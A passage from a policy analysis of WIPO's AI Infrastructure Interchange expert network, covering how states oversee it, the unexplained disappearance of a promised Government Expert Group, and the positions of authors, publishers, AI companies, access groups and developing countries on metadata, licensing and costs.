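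States can also raise AIII in their general statements to the Assemblies. In July 2026, according to WIPO's published record, the chair allowed three minutes for each regional group or minister, two for each other state and one for each observer. Delegations could submit longer statements in writing. With so little time to cover all of WIPO's work, few delegations would spend much of it on metadata.

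WIPO argues that letting the experts set the direction of their work is key to AIII's success. The private sector usually builds IP infrastructure, it says, because the tools have to fit how each industry works. This is a fair point. Keeping governments at some distance also makes sense because, if 194 states could give the network orders, its meetings might turn into the kind of negotiation that has occupied the copyright committee since 1998. But governments outside the network have only one public meeting a year in which to influence it, while companies inside can do so all year.

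A Government Expert Group might have narrowed this difference. When WIPO explained in its first factsheet how it would safeguard states' engagement, it offered to form such a group if they were interested. It later wrote in an early version of the FAQs that it had received enough interest and that the group "will be formed", with states helping to decide its exact form.

The July 2026 factsheet and the later FAQs don't mention the group. WIPO also removed the factsheet's question about safeguarding states' engagement, but kept the Annual Meeting. It has not publicly explained the changes, and there is no public sign that the group ever met. WIPO may have set it up quietly, postponed it, or decided that the Global Forum was enough.

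The Global Forum would be a poor substitute for the group. An official who runs a national copyright register needs to ask another official how to connect it to a database abroad, and a two-day meeting on the future of authorship is the wrong place for this. If WIPO has dropped the group, it should say so, because some states had apparently asked for one.

### The criticism that AIII came too early

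The Centre on Knowledge Governance objects that AIII, the tools for IP offices and the training programmes were all under way before states met at the Global Forum to consider WIPO's overall direction on AI. It asks how states will oversee this work, and how much decisions about metadata and identifiers will influence their later policy choices.

The Centre is right about the order. The Global Forum opened almost eight months after AIII's launch, and its original September date would still have been six months after the launch. But states had heard about AIII in July 2025 and had been discussing AI for years in the WIPO Conversation, so they had not been shut out before the Global Forum opened. AIII had also settled very little by November, when its first map was not yet on the forum's main page.

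The Centre also argues that WIPO is starting to design parts of the infrastructure through which AI governance will operate. This fits the trademark tools well, since WIPO is building them itself, but it fits AIII less well because the network has no mandate to build anything. The Centre's question about later policy choices is harder to answer, as the examples of the crawler and the label suggest.

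WIPO has promised to make the network's outputs public, and Tang told the Assemblies that states would receive the experts' insights "regularly". Both promises would help, but neither gives states a say before the network finishes its work, and WIPO has not specified how often "regularly" is. States could learn of a recommended default only after several large companies had adopted it, when changing it would be expensive. Publishing drafts for comment would fix much of this without giving governments a veto.

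### Authors and publishers

Authors want AIII to go further into licensing. Barone's *IAF at the 66th Series of Meetings of the WIPO Assemblies* quotes Kevin Fitzgerald, secretary general of the International Authors Forum, who hoped in July 2025 that AIII would help create licensing frameworks that work across borders. At the launch, Barone reported, Fitzgerald welcomed the technical work as a first phase and asked for licensing models as a second, "quite soon, please". Fitzgerald pointed out that WIPO had published collections of licensing and legislative models before, including a toolkit for CMOs, without requiring states to follow them.

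The request is reasonable, but it would test AIII's neutrality. AIII could publish examples from existing contracts without taking a view on whether the law requires a licence. But a WIPO model licence for AI training might seem to imply that training requires one, and a developer who relies on an exception could fairly object. The network could start with services that need a contract anyway, such as delivering clean, well-labelled files that are not on the open web.

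Publishers share some of these aims. In a statement at the launch, the International Publishers Association (2026) asked for "consent, credit and compensation" when AI platforms use its members' work. Much of the work on credit is the technical task of keeping names attached to files, while consent and compensation depend far more on law and contracts.

Publishers also oppose a single solution for every creative sector, while developers of general-purpose models would much rather read one signal than ten. Engineers can probably satisfy most of both wishes by having every file state its owner and AI permissions in the same format and letting each industry add its own fields, such as the edition of a book or the performers on a recording. Publishers and developers would still have to agree on which permissions the shared fields can express.

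### AI companies and access groups

AI companies have said less publicly about what they want from AIII, although several have joined the network. Google hinted at its priorities in a post about a different event, the Global Forum on Intellectual Property. It cited an estimate by the consultancy Oxford Economics that AI could add up to $6 trillion to global GDP over ten years, and said these gains depend on countries creating the right conditions. Google had also commissioned the firm to report on how copyright rules affect the value countries get from AI.

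Google has an obvious interest in the answer, but the concern is legitimate. Each extra check on a training file costs money, and a rule that a large company can afford may stop a small one from training a model. Developers also stand to gain from AIII, because following a clear signal costs much less than arguing in court about an unclear one.

Libraries, teachers and other users of copyright works have mostly campaigned at WIPO for exceptions to copyright, and technical tools can block the uses those exceptions allow. If a national library has a legal right to copy websites for preservation, software that blocks unknown crawlers will still keep it out. A signed identity could help, but someone would have to decide which institutions qualify and whether websites must let them in.

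Access groups also worry about secrecy. *WIPO General Assembly 2026* (2026), a statement by the campaign group Knowledge Ecology International (KEI), criticizes WIPO for increasingly conducting important norm-setting negotiations "in secret". The statement does not mention AIII, whose closed meetings are not supposed to set norms. But if the network's guidelines became standard practice, the same criticism would apply to them.

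### Developing countries

Third World Network's *WIPO* (2026), a report on the July Assemblies, describes developing countries' concerns. Nepal, speaking for the least developed countries, said they lag behind in digital infrastructure, its use and its affordability. Iran warned that new technology could widen existing gaps. Brazil, India, Argentina and Namibia criticized the lack of geographical balance in WIPO's leadership or staff. Third World Network pointed out that low- and middle-income countries paid $97.9 billion in IP royalties in 2023 and received $16.6 billion.

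These remarks were about WIPO and the IP system in general, but they matter for AIII because the Secretariat runs the expert network and picks its members. Developing countries could gain a lot from shared tools that they would struggle to pay for alone, but they could also end up with tools designed around the budgets of large companies.

If connecting to a new global registry of AI permissions cost $50,000 a year, a CMO that distributes $50 million a year would spend the equivalent of 0.1% of that sum on the connection, while one that distributes $500,000 would spend 10%. Engineers can lower the cost, for example by letting small CMOs upload a spreadsheet instead of maintaining a direct connection. But it is up to the registry's funders to decide whether large CMOs should pay part of the small ones' bill.
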